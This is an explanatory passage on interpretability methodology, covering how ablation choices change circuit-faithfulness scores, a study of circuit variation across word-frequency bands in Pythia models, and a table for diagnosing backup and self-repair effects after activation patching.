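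These choices affect whole circuits as well as single components. To score a circuit's faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how well the model still performs. Seth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Miller and colleagues, which found that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-discovery methods. Scores from papers that used different replacement values therefore aren't directly comparable.

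### Different circuits for the same task

Even with one patching method, the circuit can vary with the prompts used to find it. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task in five Pythia models. The model sees five words, then a target word, then ten unrelated words. The first five words then repeat, and the model has to predict the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC, the search that removes one connection at a time, three times for each of these five word sources in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

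Most of the variation between circuits for rare and common words came from repeating the search. In Pythia-1.4b, the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared an average of 36.6% of their combined connections, while two from the same band shared 38.5%. Circuits found in one run worked about equally well on new examples from another run with the same band.

Connections found for only one band also helped on the others. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added these connections to the ones common to all bands, the gain in accuracy on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the connections' own band. In every model except the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. The circuits therefore seem to be different descriptions of largely the same mechanism.

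The connections still worked slightly better on the frequency band where the search had found them. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to resampled ablation, because it disappeared with zero ablation and wasn't statistically significant with mean ablation. This argument is fairly weak. Zero ablation left the larger models near chance, where a difference would be hard to detect. In the two largest models, the advantage was bigger with mean ablation (5 to 7 percentage points) than with resampling (2 to 3). There may be a little real specialisation by frequency.

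Bayat Makou and colleagues' method can detect different mechanisms when they exist. In small models trained to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue, they found circuits that differed in both structure and function. They also cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found systematically different circuits for different prompt templates in the IOI task. To tell real variation from noise in the search, researchers need to test each circuit on the other prompts as well as compare the circuit diagrams.

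The tests also have to keep only the connections in the circuit. Many evaluations keep every outgoing connection from any component with at least one connection in the circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, this looser test raised the accuracy of the connections common to all bands by 85 percentage points. It can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect and hide differences between circuits. These results are for connections between whole heads and MLP layers, so it is unclear whether graphs of dictionary features vary as much.

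### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose we predict from an edge that ablating its source will lower its target by 3, but the ablation barely changes the model's output. Several measurements can help explain why.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The target falls by about 3 | The edge is right, and the output doesn't depend on the target or something later compensates |
| The target barely changes, but another of its inputs does | A backup or a brake offsets the edge |
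| Ablating the source and a suspected backup together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects | The two are at least partly redundant |
| The output changes with zero ablation but not with mean or resampled ablation | The source supplies a constant level, or zero ablation has disturbed normalisation |
| The pattern disappears on new prompts | The original finding was specific to the prompts or due to noise |

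If the target barely changes after patching, the next step is to check which of its other inputs changed and freeze them one at a time. If freezing an input restores most of the predicted drop, that input was compensating for the patch. Freezing the normalisation denominators tests in the same way whether normalisation was compensating.

Joint ablations also need controls that do similar damage, such as the other sets of three heads that Gong and colleagues ablated. Researchers should choose the suspected backups on one set of prompts and test them on another. Self-repair varies so much between tokens that the held-out results should include the effect on each prompt as well as the average.
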